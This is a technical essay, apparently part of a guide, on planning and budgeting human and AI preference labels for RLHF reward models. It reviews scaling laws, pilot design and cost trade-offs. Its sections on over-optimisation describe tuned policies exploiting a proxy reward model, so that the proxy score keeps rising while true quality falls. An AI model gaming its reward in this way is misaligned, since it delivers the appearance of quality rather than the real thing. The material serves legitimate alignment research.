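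*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models an annotator who judges some pairs carefully and guesses on the rest. On three of four datasets, even an ideal expert would have to check 100 to 500 of an annotator's labels to identify partial carelessness reliably, because most pairs were closely matched.

They suggest giving annotators some pairs twice instead. If careful people repeat their choice 95% of the time, someone who takes care on only 80% of pairs and guesses on the rest repeats it 86% of the time. With 100 repeated pairs, which cost $67, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, small enough to detect that 9-point difference. But an annotator who always picks the longer answer will repeat every choice and pass the test, so the company still needs some expert checks.

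The same paper compares ways of tying pay to these checks. If pay rises in proportion to measured quality, the company's loss from not observing effort directly shrinks roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of checked labels. With a single bonus for passing a threshold, the loss shrinks only slightly faster than 1/√n. Four times as many checks would cut the loss to about a quarter with proportional pay and to a little under half with the bonus. The result assumes that annotators weigh pay against effort rationally, and it doesn't measure how real annotators respond to a bonus.

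Training annotators can also bring their choices closer to the model that the learning algorithm assumes. This matters for tasks with several steps, where an annotator might judge a conversation by the rewards collected along the way or by how far the decisions fell short of the best possible. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, taught people one of these rules in a simple driving game, with ten people in each group and 50 pairs per person.

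Training people in either rule made their labels fit that rule better, but only training in the second rule led to better learned rewards. When people learned a rule in one game and then labelled another, only the first rule carried over. The researchers suspect that the second was too tiring to apply in a new game. The two rules mostly coincide for single answers, so the company would gain little from such training unless it tunes on whole conversations.

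### When groups want different replies

More data can't resolve a lasting disagreement. Suppose half the customers want a one-line reply and half want step-by-step instructions. Each customer assigns a reward of 2 to their preferred style, 0 to a medium-length reply and −6 to the opposite style. These values lie outside the running example's range.

Across all customers, the medium reply beats either of the others 56% of the time, because customers who dislike a style reject it almost every time. The reward model therefore ranks the medium reply first, even though it is nobody's favourite. At β = 0.1, if the reference policy gives all three replies equally often, the tuned assistant gives the medium reply 84% of the time. A million more comparisons would only make the estimate of the same average more precise. The medium reply may be a fair compromise, but the company wouldn't know that its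 customers disagreed and that it had compromised between them.

Standard training can hide disagreement between annotators altogether. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) notes that developers usually reduce the annotators' labels to a majority vote before training a reward model. It finds that the gap between a reward model's scores for two responses is about as large when annotators disagree as when they agree.

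The cheapest remedy is to include information about the customer in the prompt, so that a single reward model can score the same reply differently for different people. If the groups need separate rewards with 50 parameters each, the earlier formula gives 20,000 comparisons per group, or 80,000 ($53,600) for four groups. If a group supplies only 5% of the annotators, the company would have to collect 400,000 labels to get 20,000 from that group, so it is much cheaper to recruit from small groups deliberately.

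Learning a separate reward for each customer requires some structure shared across customers. Even if each reward were a weighted mix of three known functions, the same formula would give 1,200 comparisons per customer for a gap of 0.05. These figures come only from counting parameters, with constants and coverage set to one, so they are rougher than the bounds for a single reward.

### Preferences that fit no reward

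Cyclic preferences, such as the earlier 60-to-40 example with answers A, B and C, fit no reward function even if all customers agree. In *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) instead directly learn the probability that one answer beats another. They look for a policy that no other policy beats when a KL penalty is applied to both. In the example, that policy gives each answer a third of the time if the penalty is weak.

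With a fixed batch of data and N candidate preference functions, their bound requires

n = 32 · C · log(N/δ) / ε²

comparisons. The gap ε is now a loss in win probability, so with weak regularisation a gap of 0.05 means that no competitor wins more than 55% of the time. The rate is the same slow rate as for rewards, but the class of functions can be much larger. If preferences depend on how each of the 50 features of one answer interacts with the features of the other, there are 1,225 parameters to learn. Setting constants and coverage to one, as for the reward model, gives 490,000 comparisons ($328,300) instead of 20,000.

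Here C also depends on how well the data cover every possible opponent, so single-policy coverage is not enough. Ye and colleagues measured an average KL divergence of 456 nats between two sizes of Google's Gemma model. They concluded that a fixed dataset is unlikely to be enough, so they recommend collecting labels on new answers during training.

They also trained a reward model and a general preference model from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same data. On a public benchmark, the preference model was right on 94.8% of reasoning pairs and the reward model on 87.8%, but the two models were within two percentage points on chat and safety. The preference model may do better on reasoning simply because it takes both answers as input together, which makes an error easier to detect, so its advantage is weak evidence that people's preferences are cyclic.

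## Running a pilot and extrapolating to large neural networks

The estimates so far assume a reward model with 50 parameters, but even the smallest one in a recent scaling study has 600 million. Putting that number into d_R/ε² gives 240 billion comparisons for a gap of 0.05, which would cost about $160 billion. In practice, networks of that size learn useful rewards from thousands of labels. Planners therefore train on small batches first, fit a curve to the results and extrapolate.

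### Why the number of weights is the wrong count

A pretrained network already contains most of what it needs, and tuning changes it in comparatively few directions, whereas the linear formula assumes that the labels must determine every parameter from scratch. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tuned RoBERTa, an older language model, by adjusting only 200 numbers, which a random projection turned into changes to all the weights. This gave 90% of full tuning's performance on a paraphrase recognition test. Larger models tended to need fewer numbers.

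With 200 in place of d_R, the formula gives a plausible 80,000 comparisons, but the company can't know whether 200 is right for its task without doing the training it wants to plan. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) has the same limitation. It finds that a measure of effective dimension falls as networks get wider or deeper, but it calculates that measure from networks that are already trained.

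Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, explains why extra weights can be harmless. A polynomial with many terms still fits a straight line to straight data if training penalises the higher terms more heavily. What matters is how simple the fitted model is, which one can measure by its compressed size. If the trained model compresses to B bits, its error rate on new data exceeds its training error by at most about

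√(B · log 2 / (2n)).

Bounds of this kind are informative for some models with billions of parameters, but preference datasets are usually too small for them. Even if a reward model could be compressed to one kilobyte (8,000 bits), guaranteeing that its error rate on new pairs is within five percentage points of its training error would take 1.1 million comparisons. Bounds based on the network's architecture are much worse. Luo and colleagues' bound contains the term √(depth × number of weights / n), where n is the number of comparisons, so for a network with 30 layers and 600 million weights it guarantees nothing until n exceeds 18 billion.

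### Over-optimisation curves

A pilot has to measure how much better the tuned policy's answers are, which is expensive to do with people. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a gold reward model, a model with 6 billion parameters whose scores they treated as the truth. They used its labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimised a policy against each proxy.

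Write K for the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy. As K grew, the gold reward first rose roughly with √K and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. This is over-optimisation. With a and b as fitted constants, the gain in gold reward was

a√K − bK for best-of-N selection, and

√K · (a − b log √K) for reinforcement learning.

For best-of-N, K is log N − (N − 1)/N. For example, if a = 1 and b = 0.2, the gain peaks at 6.25 nats (choosing among about 1,400 answers) and returns to zero at 25 nats. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results up to 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted results up to 10 nats.

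The constants changed smoothly with proxy size, but Gao and colleagues found no equally regular pattern for the number of comparisons. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Repeating the same data didn't help. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave a held-out loss of 0.684, compared with 0.655 for one pass over 8,000 and 0.693 for guessing.

DPO also over-optimises, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold reward.

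With an imperfect reward model, the true reward does not always rise to a peak and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that the same error in every reward does no harm, however hard the developer selects. The true reward can also fall from the start, depending on which answers the proxy overrates.

A curve can also flatten when the reward model is perfect. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, show that the regularised optimum's gain in reward is exactly

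β · [KL(π_opt ‖ π_ref) + KL(π_ref ‖ π_opt)].

This follows from writing the reward as β log(π_opt/π_ref) + β log Z, averaging it over each policy and taking the difference. If rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the gain is σ√(2K), which is the square-root law. Other distributions can give less. For example, if half of the reference policy's answers are right and half wrong, perfect selection raises accuracy by 50 percentage points, to its maximum, at K = 0.69 nats.

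### A law for the number of comparisons

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed the missing law for data in September 2026. They find that the gain over the reference policy grows as

√min(log n, K),

where n is the number of comparisons (M in their notation) and K is now the divergence budget, the most that the policy may diverge from the reference.

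In their theoretical model, every possible answer has an independent, normally distributed reward, and each answer is suitable for a given prompt with probability p. The developer sees n comparisons, then receives a prompt and chooses a suitable answer. They prove that the gain is at most

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pn)}).

The proof combines two limits. First, a policy that ignores rewards earns the average reward, and a policy K nats away from it can earn at most K/t + tσ²/2 more, for any positive t. Choosing t to minimize this bound gives σ√(2K). Second, n comparisons cover at most 2n answers, of which about 2pn suit the prompt. Every other answer has the average expected reward, so the developer can do no better than pick the best of about 2pn normal draws, which earns about σ√(2 log(2pn)) more than the average.

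A well-chosen set of pairs comes within a factor of about √2 of this limit when n and K are large. Comparing every pair among √(2n) answers puts them all in order, and the developer can then pick the best suitable one. The factor is about √2 because log √n is half of log n. The same factor applies with noisy Bradley–Terry labels if the developer ranks answers by their share of wins.

Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A fixed policy wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave 300 separate pairs per prompt. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons by adding prompts, then scored 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-N selection achieved at any N. They also replaced best-of-N with exponential tilting, which reweights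 the same answers in the way the optimal policy would.

The table shows how much of the variation in this peak gain each curve explains, where 1 is a perfect fit. Each curve has two fitted constants.

| Proxy | Labels | Method | √log n | log n | √n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Exact | Best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 |
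| 4 billion | Exact | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 |

The data clearly rule out growth as fast as √n. They barely separate √log n from log n for the smallest proxy, and with noisy labels log n fits slightly better. With exact labels, √log n fits better for the two larger proxies by a statistically significant margin. The √log n and log n curves are hard to tell apart because, between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, they differ by at most about 4% of the total rise. But going from 300,000 to 30 million comparisons would add 59% of the rise already seen if growth follows √log n, and 74% if it follows log n.

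The theory doesn't fully explain why the law fits. If rewards were independent, the gain from comparing separate pairs could never exceed 0.56σ, because the developer would only learn which of two answers was better. There would be no gain on new prompts, whose answers nobody had compared. The proxies improved on new prompts because they generalise from one answer to another, which the theoretical model rules out. The gold rewards also weren't quite normally distributed. The law is therefore best treated as an empirical regularity for this kind of setup. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and actual policy training to future work.

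### Letting the divergence grow with the data

The law suggests increasing K with log n, by about 0.7 nats for each doubling of the data and 2.3 for each tenfold increase. If K is much smaller than log(pn), the policy can't use the information in the labels, so more comparisons help little. If K is much larger, further divergence risks over-optimisation. The experiments measured the peak gain and did not directly test this rule for choosing K.

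For normally distributed rewards, K = log n corresponds to β = σ/√(2 log n). If σ is 0.2, β falls only from 0.045 at 20,000 comparisons to 0.038 at a million. The earlier rule, β = √(d_R/(M·n)), assumes a fixed best policy, here at a distance of M = 1 nat, so it lowers β from 0.05 to 0.007 over the same range.

The gain also grows slowly with more data. Going from 10,000 to a million comparisons raises √log n by about 22%, from 3.03 to 3.72, while the cost rises from $6,700 to $670,000. Going from 20,000 to 40,000 raises it by 3.4%. The gain itself would rise by these percentages only if it were proportional to √log n, but the fitted curves also include a constant, and the gain depends on p as well. If each answer suits only 1% of prompts (p = 0.01), the same hundredfold increase in comparisons raises √log(pn) by 41%.

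### Two different square roots

A gain that grows as √log n is compatible with the earlier √(d_R/n) because the two formulas measure different things. √(d_R/n) is the distance to a fixed best policy, which a hundred times the data cuts to a tenth. √log n describes how good an answer the developer can find as better answers become rarer.

Suppose rewards follow a normal distribution and the company wants each answer to be as good as the best of 100 from the reference policy. That target is 2.5σ above the average. Collecting a hundred times as many labels might reduce the policy's shortfall from 0.5σ to 0.05σ. The company could then aim for the best of 10,000 answers, which is 3.9σ above the average. These answers are a hundred times rarer but only 1.3σ better.

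The formulas also make different assumptions about what must be learned. In the linear model, 50 weights determine the reward of every answer. In Aouad and colleagues' model, each answer has its own reward, so the number of unknowns grows with the number of answers considered. A real reward model probably lies between the two. In the running example, the gain also can't grow forever, because no reward exceeds 1.

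### When more data does not help

A gold reward model applies one consistent standard, which real preferences often lack. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trained models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites whose users vote on answers.

More data helped models of every size spot answers with deliberately inserted errors or irrelevant content, and their loss on these tests fell as a power law. On six tests with a correct answer, in areas such as maths and coding, the smallest model didn't improve on any, the 7-billion-parameter model improved on two but got worse on some of the harder ones, and the 72-billion-parameter model improved on all of them. On subjective preferences, no model improved steadily, whether the labels came from the public, trained annotators or GPT-4.

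Wang and colleagues attribute part of this to style. Early in training, a model correctly ranked 82% of pairs in which people preferred the longer answer, but only 57% of pairs in which they preferred the shorter one. With more data it relied less on length, which lowered its score wherever the judges favoured long answers. The 72-billion-parameter model did best on AlpacaEval after 0.6 million pairs, but kept improving until 10 million on Arena-Hard, whose instructions ask for concise answers. Even after adjusting for style, scores did not clearly improve with more data, so other differences must also matter.

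The flat curves on subjective tests don't show that a company's own labels would stop helping, because the models trained on StackExchange users' votes while the tests reflected other people's tastes. Training on the large dataset first also helped with later training. When the 72-billion-parameter model trained on about 7,000 human comparisons, starting from WorldPM raised its accuracy on one coding test from 60.8% to 69.3%. With about 800,000 comparisons, the gain was smaller, from 72.2% to 73.5%.

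An earlier study, *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024), found that RLHF benefits less from scale than pretraining does. It used reward models and policies of 9 to 200 billion parameters. With a fixed 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain from RLHF on reasoning tests fell from 4.4% for the smallest policy to 1.9% for the largest. During training, the learned reward kept rising while most reasoning scores soon levelled off. In the reward model's training data, new questions helped more than extra answers to the same questions.

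### A pilot for the support assistant

Suppose the company is considering 200,000 comparisons, which would cost $134,000. It could start with a pilot of 9,000, costing $6,030:

1. Draw 9,000 prompts at random from real customer questions, have the reference policy write two answers to each, and collect one label per pair. Keep 1,000 pairs for testing.
2. Train the reward model on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 comparisons, at the size planned for the final run. Repeat the smaller runs with different random subsets to see how much the results vary, and record the loss on the test pairs.
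3. Fit several curves to the first three sizes, such as √log n, log n and a power law that levels off. Discard those that predict the result at 8,000 badly, and keep all the rest.
4. Choose the divergence with a simulation. Let a large public reward model label the same pairs, train proxies on those labels, and find the K at which its score peaks for each amount of data. If the best K follows log n, it should rise by about 2.1 nats between 1,000 and 8,000 comparisons.
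5. Tune the policy at the chosen divergence and have people compare its answers with the reference policy's.
6. Buy another 8,000 comparisons and check the forecast before ordering the rest.

The 8,000 training comparisons remain useful for the final model, so little of the money is lost.

People can check the final policy, but measuring the whole curve with human win rates would take too many comparisons. Suppose a policy based on 2,000 comparisons wins 60% of the time, and its reward advantage grows as √log n. At 8,000 comparisons, it would win 60.8% of the time. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 52,000 comparisons for each of the two policies, far more than the pilot uses. Held-out loss takes fewer comparisons to measure, and Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with equal held-out loss are equally robust to optimisation.

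The company can also forecast the effect of tuning before it trains a policy. It would sample answers from the reference policy, weight each by the exponential of its learned reward divided by β, and calculate how much the weighting raises a separate quality score, following the method of Monteiro Paes and colleagues. The estimate is reliable only while the weight is spread across many answers. A policy with a KL divergence of K nats from the reference policy favours answers that appear roughly once in e^K samples, so 256 samples per prompt allow forecasts up to about 5 nats.

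Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, use human ratings as the quality score. Several people rate each answer in a small sample, perhaps 300 answers, and the forecast is

gain ≈ A√K + BK.

A measures how closely the learned reward follows the ratings. B corrects for whether the highest-scoring answers are better or worse than that relationship suggests. On held-out summaries and translations, A and B together predicted the gain more accurately than A alone. But the tests went only up to 0.10 nats, and even choosing the better of two answers takes 0.19. The method can show whether optimizing a reward model initially improves ratings, but it can't show when further optimization stops improving them.

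### How the forecast can mislead

Several curves can fit a pilot equally well but predict different results for the full project. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted two curves to reinforcement learning runs on reasoning tasks, one that keeps rising with the logarithm of computing power and one that levels off. The fits were often almost identical. When the researchers extended the runs to nearly twice the computing power, one run followed the rising curve more closely and the other levelled off. The company's plan extrapolates 25-fold from its pilot, and Asghari and colleagues extrapolate much further when they project that a million labels could match a billion.

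A pilot also can't reveal a sudden change beyond its range. The 72-billion-parameter model in WorldPM trained smoothly for 12.6 million pairs, and then its loss dropped abruptly. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, a pilot with 1,500 comparisons would have made preference data look useless, although results improved steadily above 2,000.

Best-of-N selection is convenient for a pilot because it requires no policy training, but it tends to overestimate the gain that training will achieve. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that it came close to the best possible reward at each divergence, while two common reinforcement learning algorithms fell well short. Hou and colleagues also saw much larger gains from best-of-N than from training. When Choi and colleagues trained a model with DPO, it achieved about half the gain that ideal reweighting would give at the same divergence. The company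 should therefore tune at least one full-size policy with the method it plans to use, because a small policy usually gains more than a large one.

The forecast assumes that later comparisons will resemble the first 9,000. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), raising the share of newly collected prompts from 10% to 20% or 50% made the tuned model worse, apparently because good prompts were scarce. If the company runs out of varied customer questions, or hires less careful annotators to label faster, its results will fall below the forecast curve. The simulation in step 4 would not show this drop, because the public reward model labels every pair by the same standard, including any bias toward long answers that customers don't share.

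## Dividing the budget between people, AI labels and demonstrations

The costs so far assume that the company buys human comparisons at $0.67 each. It could also have an AI model choose between the answers for about a tenth of a cent per comparison, or pay people to write demonstrations, which are good answers for the model in training to imitate. How much the company learns from a fixed budget depends on how it divides the money among the three.

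### Prices and usable comparisons

The $0.67 comes from *RLAIF vs. RLHF* and reflects Google Cloud's annotation prices in 2023. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that their labels cost $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. They had fewer than 20 annotators, who took between ten seconds and five minutes per pair. Five minutes for $0.70 comes to $8.40 an hour, and some researchers labelled pairs without pay, so a company would probably pay more for difficult pairs. The team produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, so 20,000 comparisons would take about two months at that pace.

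AI labels are far cheaper than human ones. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, paid $0.0011 for each comparison and $0.0023 for each demonstration generated with OpenAI's GPT-4o in February 2025. One human comparison costs about as much as 600 of these comparisons. They cite a 2021 estimate of $0.50 to $1.00 for a human demonstration, which seems low for a careful reply to a customer.

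Experts cost much more. In October 2026, recruiters were offering attorneys up to $400 an hour to help train AI models, condensed matter physicists $170 and software engineers up to $120, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. At those rates, a five-minute comparison costs about $33 from an attorney, $14 from a physicist or $10 from an engineer. Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, assume $100 for each example an expert creates, and estimate that spending on data labelling in 2024 was 3.1 times the cost of computation for leading models. That ratio is probably too high, because it compares the labelling companies' whole revenue with the cost of only the final training runs of a few released models.

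The list price also leaves out labels that the buyer pays for but can't use. In *Preference Data*, Lambert describes a smaller contract as one of about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over about six weeks. Buyers use the first weeks to calibrate the work and expect to throw out more of the early batches. Data that doesn't fit the buyer's training software often goes stale. Lambert thinks companies have probably spent millions of dollars on comparisons that never went into a final model.

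Suppose the company discards 20% of its labels, uses 5% of the rest as repeats to check consistency, and keeps 10% of what remains for testing. That leaves 68% of the labels for training, so each training label costs $0.98 instead of the list price of $0.67. If random mistakes flip 10% of the training labels, the company pays about $1.53 for as much information as one clean label provides. The examples below use the list price to stay comparable with earlier sections.

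### Cheap labels with a bias

Buying more labels reduces random noise but not a bias that all the labels share. If an AI judge consistently overrates long answers, a million of its labels will only measure that mistake more precisely. With b for the typical error that the bias causes in a reward difference, and constants set to one as before, the mean squared error of a reward model trained on n AI labels is about

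b² + d_R/n.

For $13,400, the company could buy 12.2 million AI labels. With 50 parameters, noise would then contribute an error of only 0.002, so almost all the error would come from bias. The table shows how many unbiased human comparisons would give the same error.

| Bias of the AI labels | Equivalent human comparisons | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1,250 | $838 |
| 0.10 | 5,000 | $3,350 |
| 0.05 | 20,000 | $13,400 |
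| 0.02 | 125,000 | $83,750 |

If the company must spend its $13,400 on one kind of label, it should choose AI labels only when their bias is below 0.05. It can't determine this from the AI labels alone.

Bias can also do more damage than random error of the same size, because it pushes the policy in the same direction on every prompt. At β = 0.1, overrating long answers by 0.1 multiplies their odds by about 2.7. Combining several AI judges reduces bias only to the extent that their biases differ.

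### How people and models shared the work in Skywork-Reward-V2

Liu and colleagues wanted the scale of AI labelling without its biases. They collected 40 million comparisons from more than 40 public sources and selected 26 million to train reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

The first stage had eight rounds and covered about a million pairs. In each round, people carefully checked a small set of pairs. They could consult search engines and AI assistants but had to make the final judgement themselves. The researchers trained a reward model on AI-labelled pairs and tested it on the human-checked ones. For each pair that the model ranked wrongly, they added up to eight similar new pairs, but they added only one for each pair that it ranked correctly with 90% confidence. AI judges then labelled the new pairs, with similar human-checked examples in their prompts.

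The second stage needed no further human labels. The researchers trained another reward model on the human-checked pairs alone. They used it, together with the AI judges and the best model from the first stage, to decide which of the remaining public comparisons to keep.

People fully checked fewer than 500,000 pairs, less than 2% of the final dataset. The number may be much lower, since 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for nine months comes to about 100,000.

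Several ablations, experiments that remove or change one part of a method, suggest that this small share was essential. The table shows each version's average score on reward model benchmarks after eight rounds. All versions started between 70 and 73.

| Method of curation | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 72.2 |
| AI judges and a reward model, without people | 74.2 |
| People and AI judges | 79.0 |
| People and AI judges, also reversing labels they judged wrong | 83.0 |

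Adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the initial training set did not improve the reward model. But about 290,000 curated pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

Human labels helped much more when annotators had good tools. In a separate test, the starting model scored 71.0. Labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score to 71.4, but this gain may be chance, since differences between the sets of pairs used in the test could change the score by up to 0.6. With AI-written notes on what a good answer needed, the score rose to 72.1, and with the full procedure, which included search engines and AI assistants, it rose to 74.2. Human labels based on quick judgements may therefore be much less useful than those annotators have checked.

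These results may not apply to the company's customers. The annotators prioritized pairs with an objectively better answer and discarded those they couldn't decide, so the data contain less information about matters of taste, such as how formal a reply should be. In addition, many of the AI judges were models from 2024 and early 2025, and current models may need less human guidance.

The paper's budgeting example also exceeds its $50,000 budget. It includes 50,000 human labels at $0.50 each, 500,000 AI labels at $0.05 each, and several million automatically filtered pairs at $0.01 each. The human and AI labels alone cost $50,000, and three million filtered pairs would add $30,000.

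### When comparisons deserve a share of the budget

Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, work out when it is worth buying any comparisons. In their setting, two AI models each guess a quantity, such as how polite a request is. A researcher can pay for the true value, or pay less for a comparison that shows which guess is closer to it. The researcher wants the most precise estimate of some property of the whole population, such as how strongly politeness is related to words like "maybe".

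Each example moves the estimate up or down. Let e₁ be the variance of this effect when the true value is known, e₂ the part of that variance that the AI guesses and the comparison together can predict, and e₃ the part that the guesses alone can predict. If a true label costs ρ times as much as a comparison, the best plan includes comparisons when

ρ > (e₁ − e₃) / (e₂ − e₃).

The right-hand side is the information a true label adds to the AI guesses, divided by the information a comparison adds. Comparisons are therefore worth buying if they add more information per dollar than true labels do.

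The condition follows from the variance of the best estimate. Suppose the researcher buys true labels for a share a of the examples, and at least a comparison for a share c. A true label also reveals which guess was closer, so c includes a. Apart from a factor for the number of examples, the variance is

e₃ + (e₂ − e₃)/c + (e₁ − e₂)/a.

Measured in comparisons, the cost per example is (ρ − 1)a + c. For a fixed cost, the variance is smallest when

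c/a = √((ρ − 1)(e₂ − e₃)/(e₁ − e₂)).

If this ratio is above 1, some examples should get only a comparison, and rearranging that inequality gives the condition above. Comparisons can't replace true labels entirely unless a comparison already contains everything a true label would add, because otherwise the last term of the variance grows without limit as *a* approaches zero.

If e₁ = 1, e₂ = 0.6 and e₃ = 0.4, the information ratio is 3, so comparisons are worth buying if a true label costs more than three of them. If the company treats a five-minute review by a $120-an-hour engineer as a true label, that label costs $10, as much as about 15 comparisons. Under the best plan, about 1.6 examples then get only a comparison for each example that gets a review. But the part of the variance that depends on labels is only 12% lower than if the company spent everything on reviews, so an error in the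 assumed values could easily cancel the benefit.

Dong and colleagues tested their method on 5,512 online requests that people had rated for politeness, using guesses from GPT-4o-mini and a DeepSeek model. When a true label cost as much as 20 to 200 comparisons, the method gave narrower confidence intervals than buying only true labels, and its intervals still contained the correct value about 90% of the time, as intended. They derived the comparisons from the human ratings instead of asking people to make them, so the test did not include careless comparisons. The method needs an initial batch of fully labelled examples to estimate the three variances.

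### Demonstrations or comparisons

Raghavendra and colleagues studied how to divide a budget between demonstrations and comparisons. They trained models on demonstrations first and then on comparisons with DPO. Their main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on summarisation, helpfulness, instruction following and school maths. Budgets ranged from 100 to 20,000 examples, and demonstrations made up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of each budget.

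Demonstrations alone worked best for budgets below about 1,000 examples. With larger budgets, a higher share of comparisons generally gave better results, as long as some demonstrations remained. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with 25% demonstrations did about as well as 20,000 examples with 75% demonstrations.

Leaving out demonstrations worked badly, especially in maths. With 10,000 examples, using demonstrations for a tenth or less of them improved maths results by 15 to 20%. The untuned model often gave an answer without any working, even when told to reason step by step, and training on comparisons alone did not teach it the required format. This may be because, under the earlier formula for the optimal policy, an answer format that the reference policy almost never uses remains unlikely unless the reward difference is large relative to β. Lowering β did improve maths results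 slightly.

These conclusions mostly held when the prices changed. Raghavendra and colleagues estimated that a human demonstration costs as much as one to two comparisons, although the figures they cite imply about 0.75 to 1.5. They also simulated demonstrations costing 10, 5, 2, 1 and 0.2 times as much as a comparison. Spending mainly on demonstrations was worthwhile only when the budget was small or a demonstration cost much less than a comparison.

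If a company's model can't yet write acceptable support replies, a reasonable first plan for $13,400 is to buy 1,340 demonstrations at $1 each and 18,000 comparisons. A company whose reference policy already writes acceptable replies can probably spend the whole budget on comparisons.

### Finding the split with a small model

*Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (Wang, Verma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a good split for a small model also works for a larger one. The experiments used the same four tasks, with models of up to 14 billion parameters trained using either DPO or GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores newly generated answers.

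The best split did not always carry over from small models to larger ones, but many splits performed almost equally well. On most tasks, the splits that kept at least 90% of the best performance spanned 55% to 75% of the possible range. The researchers therefore recommend trying five splits on the smallest model, finding those within 5% or 10% of the best result, and using their midpoint for the large model. In their runs with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the recommended split came within 5% of the larger model's best result in 94.3% of cases and within 10% in 97.1%.

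An even split was less reliable. The table shows how often each approach came within 5% of the best result.

| Model family and task | Split from the small model | Even split |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, helpfulness | 95% | 20% |
| Llama, instruction following | 95% | 40% |
| Qwen 2.5, instruction following | 90% | 60% |

With a 10% tolerance, the even split succeeded in 70% to 100% of cases, so the test on a small model matters most when the company needs a result close to the best.

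The price of a demonstration relative to a comparison affects how precise the split has to be. As the price of a demonstration rose from that of one comparison to that of ten, the range of good splits generally widened. When a demonstration cost half as much as a comparison, only one of the tested splits was good enough on the smallest model, but that split also worked on the larger ones.

A split that scores within 10% of the best can still miss most of the benefit of tuning. On the helpfulness task, Qwen 2.5 7B scored about 2.0 without tuning and 2.3 at best, so a split that raised its score to only 2.07 would count as nearly optimal.

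The test on a small model is also cheap only if the company already has the data. Wang and colleagues put the computing cost of trying five splits of 10,000 examples at about $2.10. But testing splits from 0% to 100% demonstrations at the full budget requires a full budget's worth of both kinds of data, which would double the company's spending on human labels. Running the test on public or AI-generated data for a similar task is cheaper, but the best split for human data may be different.

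### What $13,400 buys

If the company spends the whole $13,400 on people, it gets 20,000 comparisons and a typical reward error of 0.05. It could instead spend a tenth of the money, $1,340, on 1.2 million AI labels and the remaining $12,060 on 18,000 human comparisons.

The company would first fit all 50 reward weights to the AI labels. It would then keep that reward fixed and use the human comparisons to estimate a correction to it. If the AI judge's bias involves only k features, the correction has k weights, and the squared error is about

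50/1,218,000 + k/18,000.

One of the corrections should rescale the whole AI reward, because an AI judge that gives the same verdict every time it compares the same two answers makes them look further apart than human choices do.

The table compares this plan with two others, assuming the uncorrected bias of the AI labels is 0.1. In the last plan, the company pays twice as much per human label so annotators can look up facts and policies.

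| Plan | Human labels | AI labels | Error if the bias involves 5 features | Error if it involves all 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 20,000 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| AI only | 0 | 12.2 million | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Mix | 18,000 | 1.2 million | 0.018 | 0.053 |
| Mix with checked human labels | 9,000 | 1.2 million | 0.024 | 0.075 |

If the bias is simple, the mix is as accurate as about 157,000 human comparisons, which would cost $105,000. If the bias involves every feature, the human labels have to correct all 50 weights, and the AI labels save nothing. The last plan looks worse than the ordinary mix because the calculation treats all human labels as equally accurate. It is the better choice if checking makes each label more than twice as informative, which is plausible for questions about refund rules but less plausible for questions about tone.

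The calculation also assumes that the company knows which five features to correct. Length, formatting and apologies are obvious candidates, but a bias in any uncorrected feature would remain. With constants again set to one, about 400 human comparisons, costing $268, are enough to detect a bias of 0.1 in a single suspected feature at two standard errors. The company can run that test before deciding how many AI labels to buy.

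## Deciding how much data to buy and whether to deploy

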